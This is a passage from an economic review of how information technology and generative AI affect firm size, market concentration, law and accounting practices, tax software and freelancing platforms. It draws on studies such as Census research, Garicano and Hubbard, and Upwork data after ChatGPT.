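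In their data, industries that used IT heavily became more concentrated than others after 1996, reversing the earlier trend. Turbulence also rose, meaning that firms changed places more often in the ranking by sales or market value. A company that can copy its own process to every site in a year can overtake the leader, and a newcomer can later overtake it in the same way.

### How later studies tried to establish cause

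The 2007 comparison doesn't separate the effect of IT from other changes in the same industries. *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues, 2023) used US Census records on about 5,000 firms and found that IT investment raised sales and market concentration, with smaller and less certain effects on employment. The study measured IT by spending per worker, according to a presentation by Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues (2025). Its regressions allow for other capital spending and for fixed differences between firms.

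In a summary of an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang estimate that each extra $60 of IT spending per worker adds an average of two employees and $1m in revenue per firm. For a firm of 1,000 people, that spending is only $60,000 a year. If it alone brought in $1m, every such firm would already have spent more. Firms that spend more on IT probably also do other things that help them grow, such as training staff and adopting new business practices.

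When the researchers divided each industry's firms into five groups by sales, IT was associated with higher employment in every group, but with a statistically detectable rise in revenue only among the larger firms. Wages as a share of revenue fell by about 0.1% for each 1% rise in IT spending per worker. Firms grew partly by opening more sites and entering more local markets and industries.

To test for causation, the Census researchers used an instrumental variable, something that affects IT spending but should not affect firm size in any other way. They chose the share of an industry's workers who do their jobs sitting down, since desk workers are more likely to use computers. They also related changes in firm size to changes in IT over periods of up to five years. Both methods suggest that IT caused the growth in firm size, most clearly when size is measured by revenue.

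The instrument fails if industries full of desk jobs grew more concentrated for reasons other than IT. Banking is an obvious concern because a 1994 law let US banks operate across state lines, and they could have grown afterward with the computers they already had. In a sample that includes banks, the estimated effect of IT may therefore include some of the effect of the law.

Bessen (2020), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, used the same instrument to study proprietary software, which a firm builds or commissions for itself. He estimated that proprietary IT accounts for most of the rise in industry concentration and that the four largest firms in each industry gained disproportionately. US companies were investing about $250bn a year in such software. The banking objection applies here too, and it matters more because the estimate attributes so much of the rise to one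 cause.

Bessen and Righi (2019), in *Shocking Technology*, used online résumés to identify when companies sharply increased the share of software developers in their workforce. They compared these companies' later results with those of other companies, using difference-in-differences rather than an instrumental variable. On average, productivity rose by about 5%, revenue by 11% and employment by 7%, so revenue per employee rose by nearly 4%. In mature industries, employment grew little or fell.

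Companies choose when to hire developers, though. Bessen and Righi describe Danske Bank, which hired many in 2007 to integrate the systems of banks it had acquired in the Baltic countries. Those acquisitions would have raised its revenue anyway. Bessen and Righi's statistical controls for such shocks reduce the problem but depend on assumptions about how firms respond to the shocks.

### Cheaper computing in France

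Between 1990 and 2015, the cost of using IT equipment in France fell by more than half relative to that of other capital. *Information Technology and Returns to Scale* (Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard, 2019) combines tax and accounting data on all French firms with records of their hardware and software investment from 1995 to 2007. Within an industry, larger firms used more IT relative to labour and other capital. This was true from firms with a few workers up to multinationals, whether size was measured by sales, employment or number of plants.

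If IT makes up a larger share of large firms' costs than of small firms', a fall in its price cuts large firms' costs by a larger percentage. For example, if IT is 10% of a large firm's costs and 2% of a small one's, halving its price cuts the large firm's costs by 5% and the small firm's by 1%, assuming neither changes how it works. The large firm can then lower its prices and take customers from the small one.

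Lashkari and colleagues also estimated that the elasticity of substitution between IT and other inputs is 0.39, so when IT becomes 10% cheaper relative to other inputs, firms use only about 4% more of it relative to those inputs. To identify the causal effect, they relied on assumptions about when firms choose each input and on an instrument for the price of software relative to wages. They put the estimates into a model of the economy and lowered the price of IT by as much as it fell between 1990 and 2007. The model produced about half of the observed rise in the market share of the top 1% and top 5% of firms. In the published version, Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2024) say that falling IT prices can explain much of the change in concentration.

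The estimate of one half comes from a simulation that compares two settled economies, one with expensive IT and one with cheap IT. Causes outside the model account for the other half. But the estimate doesn't depend on desk jobs or the timing of hiring, and it agrees with the American studies on the direction of the effect.

### Why the early and later results differ

Whether a study counts workers or sales can explain only part of the difference between the 1994 results and the later ones. IT raises sales more than headcount, so the choice of measure matters, but the 1994 study also measured sales per firm.

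Period and sector probably matter more. The early study covers years before enterprise software and the commercial Internet, when a company that wanted an integrated system had to write its own. The 2007 finding that concentration in IT-heavy industries reversed direction after 1996 fits this. Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues showed in their 2025 presentation that average employment per US firm has fallen in manufacturing and risen in services, retail and wholesale. The nine-year study in which firms shrank after buying IT covered only manufacturers.

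The studies also differ in what they track. An industry average falls when many small firms enter, but a study that follows existing firms leaves those entrants out. In principle, computing could make existing firms larger and also help more people start small ones. The records used in the later studies, like the Census Bureau's payroll tables, leave out solo operators.

### National and local concentration

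National concentration can rise while clients in each town gain more choice. If ten towns of equal size each have one accounting firm with all the local business, the Herfindahl index is 10,000 in every town and 1,000 nationally. If a chain then opens an office in each town and takes 40% of the work, the local index falls to 60² + 40² = 5,200, and the national one rises to 40² + 10 × 6² = 1,960.

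Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg (2023), in *The Industrial Revolution in Services*, used Census records from 1977 to 2013 for 445 industries. Top firms in American services grew mainly by entering new places, especially small and mid-sized cities, and this expansion drove the rise in national concentration. Local concentration fell in all US cities, most of all in small ones, because the newcomers took business from established local firms.

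The Cheesecake Factory, a restaurant chain, is an example of this growth. Between 2003 and 2018 it went from 61 restaurants to 214, and its headquarters staff rose from 140 to 450, while the average restaurant shrank from 233 employees to 178. Its cooks develop recipes in one central kitchen in California and can have them on every menu in seven weeks. Hospitals followed a similar path, with those in multi-site groups employing 15% of US hospital workers in 1977 and 62% in 2013.

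Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg conclude that the cause is new technology with high fixed costs and low costs per site, and that customers probably gained. But they did not measure firms' markups, and their result about local choice depends on customers buying near home, as they do with restaurant meals. A tax return can be prepared anywhere. If AI makes more professional work remote, people in a town with six accountants may choose from the same national list as people in every other town, which would make national concentration the relevant measure. Local concentration will still matter for work such as appearing in a county court.

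### A hundred years of rising concentration

US corporate concentration began to rise long before computers. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2022), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, assembled US tax statistics on all corporations from 1918 to 2018. The largest 1% held 70% of corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97% by 2018. The share of the top 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. Most of the increase came before the 1970s in manufacturing and mining, and mostly after that in services, retail and wholesale.

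Computing can't have caused the rise in manufacturing concentration in the 1940s. Kwon and colleagues think economies of scale explain rising concentration throughout the century, with larger economies of scale coming first from mass production in factories and later from IT in services. Industries that put a larger share of their investment into research and IT became more concentrated at about the same time. They also grew faster, which is hard to explain if dominant firms were simply restricting output.

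Trade and antitrust enforcement explain the rise in concentration less well. US trade expanded strongly only from around the 1970s, after much of the rise in manufacturing concentration, and services are traded less than goods. Neither the number of antitrust cases nor the budget of the Justice Department's antitrust division has a significant relationship with concentration over the century.

This weakens any estimate that attributes most of the recent rise to computing, because part of that rise may be the continuation of an older trend. It also supports a role for IT in services, where concentration rose as computers spread. The French estimate of about half seems more plausible than "most", though it comes from a different country.

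The series is a limited guide to professional services. The top 1% of US corporations is tens of thousands of companies, so its share of assets is weak evidence of whether four firms dominate audit. The main series also leaves out partnerships, which include many law and accounting firms. For the years in which Kwon and colleagues could add partnerships and sole proprietors, they found similar trends using receipts instead of assets.

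### What carries over to AI that anyone can rent

The software behind most of these results was expensive to build, and the firms that built it kept it for their own use. Rented cloud software is a closer precedent for an AI subscription. *Scaling up to the cloud* (2024) reports that cloud services raised firms' long-term sales growth, especially for smaller firms. In the US Census study, by contrast, only the larger firms had a detectable gain in revenue. The cloud paper also reports signs that cloud use moderates concentration across industries, but describes this evidence as suggestive and descriptive.

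As with earlier computing, firms have to pay to fit AI to their work. A firm that rents an AI model still has to connect the model to its files, decide which work to trust it with and retrain its people. A large firm can spread the cost of connecting files over thousands of professionals, but the cost of retraining grows with the number of people, and a solo operator has only herself to retrain.

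Custom software may give large firms less of an advantage than it did. If AI writes the code, the $5m process in the earlier example might cost $50,000. The chain of ten sites would then pay $6,000 per site and the chain of 4,000 about $1,010. The gap would shrink from nearly $500,000 per site to about $5,000, and small firms could afford tools that only large ones used to build. Cheaper code wouldn't reduce the advantage a large firm gets from its own case files.

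The French estimates apply least well to AI. They cover IT from 1995 to 2007, which mostly worked alongside employees and replaced them only to a limited degree. AI that drafts the contract itself is a much closer substitute for a junior lawyer, so the elasticity could be far above 0.39. Large firms also may not use more AI per person, since a solo operator who supervises a dozen AI agents uses far more per person than a firm whose associates each have a chatbot.

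CVS kept the benefit of its improved process because it used the software only within the company. When a supplier of rented AI improves its model, it copies the improvement to every subscriber, including a firm's competitors. The supplier then has the scale without the mass, and a professional firm keeps an advantage only in what it adds to the model and doesn't share.

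## Earlier computing in law, accounting and tax preparation

Most studies that link computers to larger firms average professional firms together with other services. For example, Wood, Shin and Devaraj (2008) found in *Technology's Effect on Firm Size* that between 1985 and 2005, firm size rose after IT investment in retail and service industries and fell after it in manufacturing. They reason that a consulting firm needs more people to earn more, so lower coordination costs encourage it to hire, while a manufacturer can often sell as much with fewer workers. An industry average can't show whether this holds for a law office. The evidence on the professions is patchier, and the best of it concerns law.

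### Market size and the shape of a law office

Garicano and Hubbard (2005), in *Managerial Leverage Is Limited By the Extent of the Market*, studied 11,633 American law offices in the 1992 Census of Services. They start from the fact that learning a field of law takes the same effort however often the lawyer uses it. A small-town lawyer who knew only patents would be idle most weeks, so she takes all kinds of cases. A large city has enough patent work to fill her time, which makes it worth learning to handle the hard cases. Routine filings would then waste her knowledge, so she passes them to associates, who are salaried lawyers. As in the knowledge hierarchies of Ide and Talamàs, she can support more associates if they can handle more of the work.

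The data fit this account. If one county had twice the employment of another, its share of lawyers in offices with at least one associate was 4.3 percentage points higher, and the gap between the smallest and largest counties was nearly 30 points. Partners with associates made up about the same share of lawyers everywhere, so almost all of the difference came from each having more associates. Big-city lawyers also take on complicated work from elsewhere, which could explain the pattern. But Garicano and Hubbard found nearly the same result for business lawyers in small, isolated counties, and again when they compared offices with equal numbers of lawyers.

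The pattern disappeared in offices that mainly served individuals, where lawyers in larger markets specialised more but were no more likely to have associates. Garicano and Hubbard suggest that most individuals' legal problems are routine, so even a small-town generalist has learned the whole range and gains little by delegating the easy ones. Lawyers who served individuals therefore gained much less from firm size.

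Market size also had little effect on the use of paralegals and other non-lawyers. In offices with business clients, their share of staff was 58% in very small markets and only 62% in very large ones. State laws bar them from advising clients or appearing in court, which in the model limits how many of them a lawyer can support. If the law treated an AI system like a paralegal, the same limit would apply to advice and court work.

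In a companion paper, *Specialization, Firms, and Markets* (2009), Garicano and Hubbard found that more lawyers work in single-field firms as markets grow, mainly in fields that deal with disputes and less in fields that structure transactions. They conclude that transaction costs between lawyers help determine which fields share a firm.

Both papers compare places, and the 1992 study has no data on computers. If computers let a lawyer sell to clients far outside her county, her market would grow, and business lawyers should then specialise more and hire more associates. This is conjecture, because a lawyer who gains distant clients may also gain distant competitors.

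### Fifteen years of change inside law offices

*Earnings Inequality and Coordination Costs* (Garicano and Hubbard, 2016) uses the same census for 1977 to 1992, when computers were entering law offices. Associates rose from 29% to 40% of lawyers in private practice, while partners in offices without associates fell from about 30% to 20%. The share of full-time private practitioners aged 35 or younger fell from 45% to 35% during the 1980s, so a surplus of cheap young lawyers doesn't explain the change.

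To measure how well partners and associates worked together, Garicano and Hubbard assume that a partner with skill z and n associates produces

z × (n + 1)^θ

where θ lies between 0 and 1. If θ is 1, coordination wastes no time. They estimate θ by dividing the cost of one more associate by average revenue per lawyer. The average rose from 0.57 in 1977 to 0.71 in 1992. Hiring a first associate therefore multiplied a partner's output by 1.48 in 1977 and by 1.63 in 1992. With four associates, the same formula gives 2.5 and 3.1.

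The gains went mostly to the lawyers at the top. A lawyer at the 95th percentile earned 3.5 times the median in 1977 and 4.8 times the median in 1992. Garicano and Hubbard attribute 69% of the widening between the 95th and 90th percentiles to changes in the number of associates per partner, but only 17% of the widening between the 90th percentile and the median. Income also became more concentrated in Chicago, where the top quarter of lawyers collected 54% of all lawyers' income in 1975 and 61% in 1995, according to the University of Chicago Chronicle.

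Three technologies could have made work easier to coordinate. Lexis and Westlaw, databases that let lawyers search case law by computer, arrived in the mid-1970s, word processors in the early 1980s and office email towards 1990. An associate who can search for precedents needs less guidance from a partner, and several people can edit one electronic draft. Large firms adopted each technology first. In the late 1970s a legal database cost over $100 an hour plus the lease of a terminal, so few small firms subscribed.

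Garicano and Hubbard tested the effect of Lexis, a legal database that added state law a few states at a time. It covered eleven states by November 1976 and all 50 by 1982. If Lexis reduced coordination costs, those costs should have fallen earlier in the first eleven states. Across all offices, they did not fall earlier there. Among offices with at least ten partners, which were the most likely to subscribe, costs did fall earlier in those states between 1977 and 1982, and the other states had caught up by 1987.

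This is close to a difference-in-differences design, but Garicano and Hubbard don't consider it conclusive. The early states include New York, California and Illinois, where something else may have changed for large offices in the same years. The result held when they allowed for separate effects in six of the largest cities. They had no record of which offices subscribed, so the link between legal databases and larger teams remains suggestive.

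### Lawyers who practise alone

The census work mostly covers partners and associates. *The Lawyer Statistical Report*, by Carson and Park, uses a national directory to count lawyers by size of practice. The share of American lawyers in private practice who worked solo fell from 64% in 1960 to 52% in 1971. From 1980, the report's counts give the following shares of all private practitioners.

| Size of practice | 1980 | 1991 | 2000 | 2005 |
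|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 48.6% | 44.7% | 48.3% | 48.6% |
| 2–10 lawyers | 31.4% | 22.5% | 21.5% | 19.9% |
| 11–100 lawyers | 16.4% | 20.2% | 15.9% | 15.4% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 3.5% | 12.6% | 14.3% | 16.1% |

Office computers can't have caused most of the decline in solo practice, because it came before 1980. After 1991 the largest firms and solo practice both gained share, while the share of practitioners in firms between them fell from 42.7% to 35.3%. The middle was therefore shrinking, at least in headcount, long before generative AI. Firms of two to ten lawyers lost the most between 1980 and 2005, falling from nearly a third of private practitioners to a fifth.

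The timing fits the idea that personal computers and email helped both the largest and the smallest practices, but the number of American lawyers also more than doubled between 1980 and 2005, and corporate clients grew larger, which could explain the same pattern. No causal study separates the effect of computers on solo practice from these changes. The category is also slightly broader than solo operators, since the only lawyer in a practice may employ a secretary or paralegal. The series ends in 2005, so it can't supply the current baseline.

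Figures on law graduates' first jobs suggest that some solo practice is a fallback. Among graduates who entered private practice, the share going solo was 7.6% in 1982 but only 2.7% in 1988, when large firms were hiring heavily (National Association for Law Placement [NALP], 2006). The share was back at 7.5% in 1993, after a recession, and fell to 2.7% in 2000 (NALP, 2012). From 1993 to 2000, the share joining firms of more than 100 lawyers rose from 22% to 41%.

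Lawyers are much more likely to work alone later in their careers. In 2005, about 29% of private practitioners under 40 were solo, compared with 54% of older ones. Some of that gap may reflect when the older lawyers entered the profession. But so few graduates start alone that many solo lawyers must have first learned the work in a firm or another employer's office.

The record for accountants is much shorter. The recent fall in the number of UK sole practitioners doesn't show what effect spreadsheets and bookkeeping software had in the 1980s and 1990s.

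### From eight audit firms to four

The best-documented change in accounting is the decline in the number of dominant firms, which were known in the 1980s as the "Big Eight". Ernst & Whinney merged with Arthur Young in June 1989, and Deloitte Haskins & Sells merged with Touche Ross two months later. Price Waterhouse and Coopers & Lybrand combined in 1998, leaving five firms. In 2002 prosecutors indicted Arthur Andersen for obstruction of justice over its work for the energy company Enron. Its clients and staff left, and the firm dissolved.

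Congress asked the General Accounting Office, its investigative agency, to explain the consolidation. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) reports that the four largest firms audited 63% of American public companies' sales in 1988, 71% in 1997 and 99% in 2002. The eight largest firms already audited 98% in 1988, so by this measure the leaders gained almost nothing from smaller firms, and concentration rose because there were fewer leaders.

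The figures do not fully separate the effect of the mergers from that of Andersen's collapse, because the biggest jump, from 1997 to 2002, covers both the 1998 merger and the collapse. Andersen's collapse showed that large clients would accept few alternatives to the Big Four. GAO followed 1,085 former Andersen clients and found that 13% moved to a firm outside the Big Four, including only one with assets above $5bn.

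Why the firms merged is a separate question, which GAO put to current and former partners. They gave four main reasons:

- Clients were expanding abroad and wanted an auditor with offices where they operated. Price Waterhouse had a network in South America, for instance, and Coopers & Lybrand had one in Europe.
- Firms wanted expertise in more industries. Ernst & Whinney specialised in healthcare and Arthur Young in technology.
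- New computer systems, audit methods and staff training needed capital. A partnership can't sell shares to raise it, so firms merged to spread the cost over more partners.
- Some firms feared falling behind larger rivals, especially if foreign affiliates then left them.

Only one of these reasons directly involves computing, and GAO didn't estimate how much computing mattered. The partners were also explaining their own or their colleagues' decisions, and GAO didn't review the Justice Department's analyses of the mergers. There is no comparison group of similar firms that had the same clients but not the new technology.

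GAO's other findings suggest that clients' size and reach mattered more than computing costs. In 2002 the Herfindahl index, based on the number of clients, was above 1,800 for audits of companies with sales over $100m and below 1,800 for companies with sales between $1m and $100m. If computing costs had been the main cause, the large firms should have had a similar advantage in small audits. Of 147 large companies that answered GAO's survey, 130 said they would not consider a firm outside the Big Four. GAO also simulated mergers among smaller firms and found that the combined firms would still lack the resources to compete significantly for the largest clients.

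Computers gave the large accounting firms a new service to sell. Management consulting, which included work on information systems, grew from 11% of the Big Eight's revenue in 1975 to 45% of the Big Five's in 1998, and partners said some mergers aimed to expand their consulting. Three of today's Big Four later sold or spun off consulting businesses, partly reversing that growth.

High concentration didn't prove that the firms were overcharging. When GAO modeled a market in which companies choose auditors on price alone, the Big Four got 64% of the clients in its sample, close to their actual 62.2%. GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) again concluded that concentration called for no immediate action. However, Treasury & Risk's *GAO Says Four Accounting Firms Is Enough* (2008) reported that in the survey for that follow-up, 82% of large public companies said they had three or fewer choices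 of auditor, and about 60% thought competition was insufficient.

### Tax software

Preparing a simple tax return doesn't require a global network, and in most American states anyone may do it for a fee. Taxpayers can also prepare their own returns with programs such as TurboTax, which fill in the forms from their answers to questions and file them electronically. By 2010, 35 to 40 million people a year were using such programs, while Americans filed roughly 140 million individual returns annually.

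The market for do-it-yourself tax software became very concentrated. In 2011 a federal court stopped H&R Block, a chain of tax-preparation offices that also sells software, from buying the maker of a rival program, TaxACT. By the court's figures, TurboTax's owner Intuit had 62.2% of the market, H&R Block 15.6% and TaxACT 12.8%. The Herfindahl index, a measure of market concentration, was already about 4,290, and the purchase would have added about 400 points.

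The court excluded human preparers from that market because it didn't expect a modest rise in software prices to send them enough users to make the rise unprofitable. This suggests that software and preparers served partly different customers, though preparers may still have lost business as the software spread.

Small preparers got software too, and programs such as Lacerte and ProSeries, which Intuit sells to professionals, let one person do the calculations, forms and filing that might otherwise need an assistant. That probably made it easier to run a one-person practice. But the court case doesn't show how many preparers opened or closed because of software, and a trend in their numbers would also reflect changes in tax law and the spread of electronic filing. Estimating the software's effect would require something like the staggered arrival of Lexis, with records of which preparers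 bought the software and when.

When a taxpayer replaces her preparer with a $50 program, the figures for professional services no longer include her spending, because it goes to a software company. They also leave out legal work that a company takes in-house.

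## Freelancing platforms before and after generative AI

Clients use freelancing platforms such as Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com to hire people for short remote jobs. The companies behind these websites log the posts, bids, contracts and payments, which makes it easier to trace work that moves away from them. By contrast, taxpayers who switched to a $50 program disappeared from the figures for professional services. Most of the sellers on the platforms work alone, so the platforms are an example of how solo operators can coordinate without sharing an owner, as Goldfarb argued they could.

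### What a platform does in place of a firm

On Upwork, a client can post a job and read the proposals, or search profiles and invite someone to apply. A profile lists the freelancer's skills, education, past jobs, ratings and hourly rate. When a contract ends, the client can leave a score and a comment, which stay on the profile for future clients to read. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026), 61% of the contracts studied were fixed-price and the rest were hourly.

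Freelancing platforms take over much of the work that makes up Coase's transaction costs. The search engine finds candidates, the ratings do part of the vetting, and a standard contract saves negotiation. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) reports that Freelancer.com ranks the bids for a job using a score that reflects the number and quality of past reviews. Clients usually pay in stages as the freelancer reaches agreed milestones, so neither side has to trust the other with the whole sum, and the site resolves disputes for a fee. Help with searching alone can increase hiring. In an experiment on oDesk, which later became Upwork, recommending candidates to employers raised the share of jobs filled by nearly 17% in one group (Horton, 2012, *Computer-Mediated Matchmaking*).

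A freelancing platform lacks most of the other things a law or accounting firm provides. Beginners have no senior colleague to check their easy work until they can do harder work. Freelancers also have no colleagues' files to draw on and nobody to finish a job if they fall ill. The client has to supervise the work but may not be able to tell a good contract from a bad one.

The ratings also have gaps. *Who Gets Blamed for the Blackout?* (2026) discusses clients who are wrong about why a freelancer went silent and a platform that keeps their error on her record. In a firm, a partner would probably have phoned the client. The same paper cites research showing that a reputation earned in one setting doesn't fully transfer to another, so a bookkeeper with 200 good reviews has to partly rebuild her reputation when she offers tax advice.

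### Beginners and the agencies that vouched for them

Freelancers without a rating struggle to enter a market that relies on ratings. A client who hires a beginner takes a risk but gets little of the reward if the beginner does well, because a good review lets the beginner charge the next client more. Firms face the same problem with juniors, but can recover the cost while the juniors stay.

Amanda Pallais measured how much the lack of a track record holds freelancers back in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014). She advertised data-entry jobs on oDesk, hired 952 of the applicants at random and posted a public evaluation of each. Over the next two months, the beginners she hired earned nearly three times as much as the beginners she turned down. Because she chose at random, the two groups should have been equally able, which means clients had been passing over beginners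 worth hiring.

Some beginners got around the problem by joining an agency, a group of freelancers who work under a shared name on the platform. Christopher Stanton and Catherine Thomas found in *Landing the First Job* (2016) that beginners in agencies were more likely to find work than similar beginners outside, and earned more. The advantage declined once good freelancers outside the agencies had built up good ratings.

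A kind of firm had thus reappeared in a market designed to work without firms. It sold a service the platform didn't supply, vouching for freelancers to clients who didn't know them. But freelancers needed this mainly at the start of their careers, which suggests that vouching alone wouldn't keep a large firm of experienced people together.

### Who gets the work, and who runs the market

*Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms* (Stanton and Thomas, 2025) cites an estimate that about 160 million people worldwide are registered on freelancing platforms. At any time, there are many more workers than jobs. The average Upwork freelancer studied in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) started a job every two to three months and made about $200 a month.

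Work on Upwork is unevenly distributed among freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang counted the contracts that 49,610 Upwork freelancers started in each quarter from 2021 to March 2026. The mean was 2.17 per freelancer, but the count was zero in 52.2% of freelancer-quarters, so freelancers who got any work in a quarter averaged about 4.5 contracts. The sample includes only people who won at least one contract in 2022 and still had a profile in 2026. Including those who never won a contract would make the distribution even more unequal.

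For many of these people, freelancing on a platform is a source of occasional income, not a professional practice, so not every registered profile represents a solo operator taking business from a firm.

A Herfindahl index of the freelancers would be close to 0, but the platforms influence who gets work. Upwork decides who appears at the top of search results, and it took in more than $689m from clients and freelancers in 2023, according to Hui and colleagues, who cite its accounts. Freelancer.com limits how many bids a person can send each month and sells memberships that raise the limit.

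Nineteen of the platform workers interviewed for *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025) described hidden charges and fees that reduced their pay. Twelve said automated systems had penalised or banned them without enough explanation or any human review, and eight objected to having to pay for visibility. A 2021 study by Hatim Rahman, summarised in *Who Gets Blamed for the Blackout?*, found that workers on a large platform couldn't tell which behaviour its changing evaluation formula rewarded. Some experimented with the system, and others restricted what they did.

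In the model of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, a partner's bargaining position depends on what she could earn without headquarters. A freelancer's ratings are an asset, but the platform controls them and she can't take them with her if she leaves. Although she owns her business, she may leave with less of it than a lawyer who leaves a firm with her clients' phone numbers.

### Fewer jobs in writing, translation and code

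OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which let economists compare freelancers' work before and after that date. Hui and colleagues used difference-in-differences on about 80,000 freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023, comparing those who offered writing, editing and proofreading with those in occupations that ChatGPT affected less. Writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2% relative to the comparison group. Their chance of starting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its usual level.

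Designers, image editors and artists had almost the same losses after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out earlier in 2022. Their jobs fell 2.1% and their earnings fell 5.2%. The tools came out at different times and affected different people, so an unrelated slump in one occupation is a poor explanation for both results. Before each release, the affected and less affected groups had followed similar trends.

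Hui and colleagues also found signs that the best-paid freelancers lost most, and later summaries made this the main story. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, quotes Hui as saying that every 1% of extra past earnings brought a further 0.5% fall in jobs and 1.7% fall in monthly income. If that were literally true, a freelancer who had earned 10% more than a colleague would lose roughly an extra 17% of her income, which is hard to believe. The estimates behind the quotation are 0.005 and 0.017. If past earnings were measured as a logarithm, as is usual, a freelancer who had earned ten times as much as another lost about an extra 4% of her income.

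The paper calls this evidence suggestive, and many of the estimates aren't statistically significant. The researchers' own summary for Brookings, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, omits that caution. The safer reading is that a strong record did not protect freelancers.

Job posts fell much further than jobs per freelancer. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) compared writing and coding posts on a large freelancing platform with posts for work that relies more on manual skills. In the journal version, writing and coding posts fell 21% relative to the others within eight months of ChatGPT's release. According to The Decoder, the data covered 1.4 million posts between July 2021 and July 2023, and posts fell by about 30% for writing and about 21% for software and web development.

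The 21% and 2% figures differ partly because the teams counted different things. Clients post many jobs that they never fill. And if some freelancers leave a shrinking market, those who remain lose less work than the market as a whole. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, observed posts and bids on the same platform. In the most exposed kinds of work, both fell, but bids fell less than posts, so each remaining job drew more bids on average.

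Some freelancers changed fields instead of leaving. Liu and colleagues found that writers and others moved into programming because ChatGPT could help them with code they had never learned to write. The average programming job paid $344.75, compared with $239.05 for other jobs. Most of those who moved had better ratings and more revenue per bid, and they gained financially, although demand for programming was also falling.

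Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, divided job posts into 116 skill groups and used an AI model to sort these by whether ChatGPT could replace the work, complement it or do neither. Demand rose only for work in the last two categories. Demand for replaceable work such as writing and translation fell by 20% to 50% relative to its earlier trend. Research reviewed in *AI and jobs* (2025) likewise found that translators completed fewer tasks and earned less by October 2023.

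In the Teutloff results, as summarized in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), demand for skilled freelancers rose in work that ChatGPT complemented, such as machine learning, but demand for novices fell. This matters more for solo practice because if beginners' jobs disappear first, Pallais's problem gets worse. Beginners need a few easy jobs to collect ratings, and those are the jobs clients can most readily give to a chatbot.

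### More sellers, and fewer ways to tell them apart

ChatGPT also made it easier to become a freelancer. *Strategic Responses to Technological Change* (Yiu, Seamans and colleagues, 2024) compared freelancers' behaviour around ChatGPT's release with their behaviour a year earlier. Some people leave a platform every year, and this comparison avoids counting those usual departures as an effect of AI. It doesn't remove other differences between the two years, such as a slowdown in hiring by technology companies.

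One study used 6.6 million monthly records on 312,143 freelancers from a single platform. New people joined after ChatGPT's release, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. The increase in bidders was especially clear in software and data work and among freelancers outside the United States, who may have used AI to get around a language barrier or a lack of training. Freelancers who had been active before the release sent 51% to 62% fewer bids, and the drop lasted nearly a year. Total contracts and earnings on the platform held steady.

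The market fragmented, with the same amount of work spread across more sellers and a smaller share going to incumbents. Accounts differ on how the incumbents reacted. According to the Wharton article, skilled freelancers in software and data bid for fewer contracts above $1,000. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, summarise a later version of the paper as finding that freelancers in exposed fields bid for higher-value contracts. The two statements may concern different groups.

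A crowd of new sellers does less harm to good ones if clients can recognise quality. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied how clients hiring programmers on Freelancer.com used to recognise it. A proposal tailored to the job took time to write, and able freelancers were more willing to spend that time. Before AI writing tools spread, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored raised the chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, a large amount given that bids in the sample ran from $30 to $250.

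After generative AI arrived, the premium for tailored proposals fell sharply, and they no longer predicted whether the freelancer would finish the job successfully. Galdin and Silbert then used the earlier data to model the market without proposals. In the model, clients hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average pay fell by 5%. Ratings and other visible profile information couldn't replace the proposals because they explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

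The percentages come from a simulation that models only one effect of AI and leaves out any change in what freelancers can do with it. Useless cover letters also matter less to professionals who get their clients by referral.

### Do clients now choose by price?

Economists call it commoditization when buyers start to treat different professionals as interchangeable and choose more by price. It would hurt expensive solo experts and help cheap ones, regardless of how the total amount of work changed. Siddiq and Zhang looked for it in 2.26 million Upwork contracts through March 2026, a much longer period than the other studies cover.

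They converted the text of each profile into numbers and predicted how many contracts a freelancer would win in a quarter from four groups of information: her description of herself, her credentials, her reputation on the platform and her hourly rate. To find how much each group contributed to a prediction, they used the Shapley value, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use to divide a firm's earnings. They then ranked job categories by the share of tasks whose time a language model could cut by at least half, and compared the change after ChatGPT across these categories.

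In translation, the most exposed category, the combined contribution of the three kinds of profile information fell by 7.8% relative to a category with no exposure, and the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. By the last four quarters, these changes had reached 10.1% and 1.8%.

The contributions of self-description, credentials, reputation and price add up to the predicted number of contracts. Contracts in translation fell by 7.0%, so the four contributions had to fall by about that much in total. The informative result is that the first three fell by almost equal amounts, while the contribution of price rose.

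More direct evidence is that clients in exposed categories shifted more towards freelancers with weaker profiles and lower prices than clients in other categories did. The advantage that freelancers with strong profiles had in winning contracts shrank by 6.2%, and by 10.3% in the last four quarters. The shift towards cheaper freelancers was 3.2%, too small to distinguish from zero, but it was 7.9% in the last four quarters. If clients had been using a high price as a sign of quality, demand should have moved towards expensive freelancers instead.

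There are several reasons for caution:

- The profiles and hourly rates come from a single snapshot in March 2026, and clients in 2022 may have seen something else. People who had closed their accounts are missing.
- The contribution of price was already changing differently in exposed categories before ChatGPT, though by only about a seventh of the later effect.
- Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the exposure scores among the 102 job categories 2,000 times to see how often chance gave results as large as theirs. For the two direct tests it did so in 35% and 41% of the shuffles, and in 17% and 12% for the last four quarters. Chance rarely produced both shifts together, in 4.4% of shuffles over the whole period and 0.5% for the last year.

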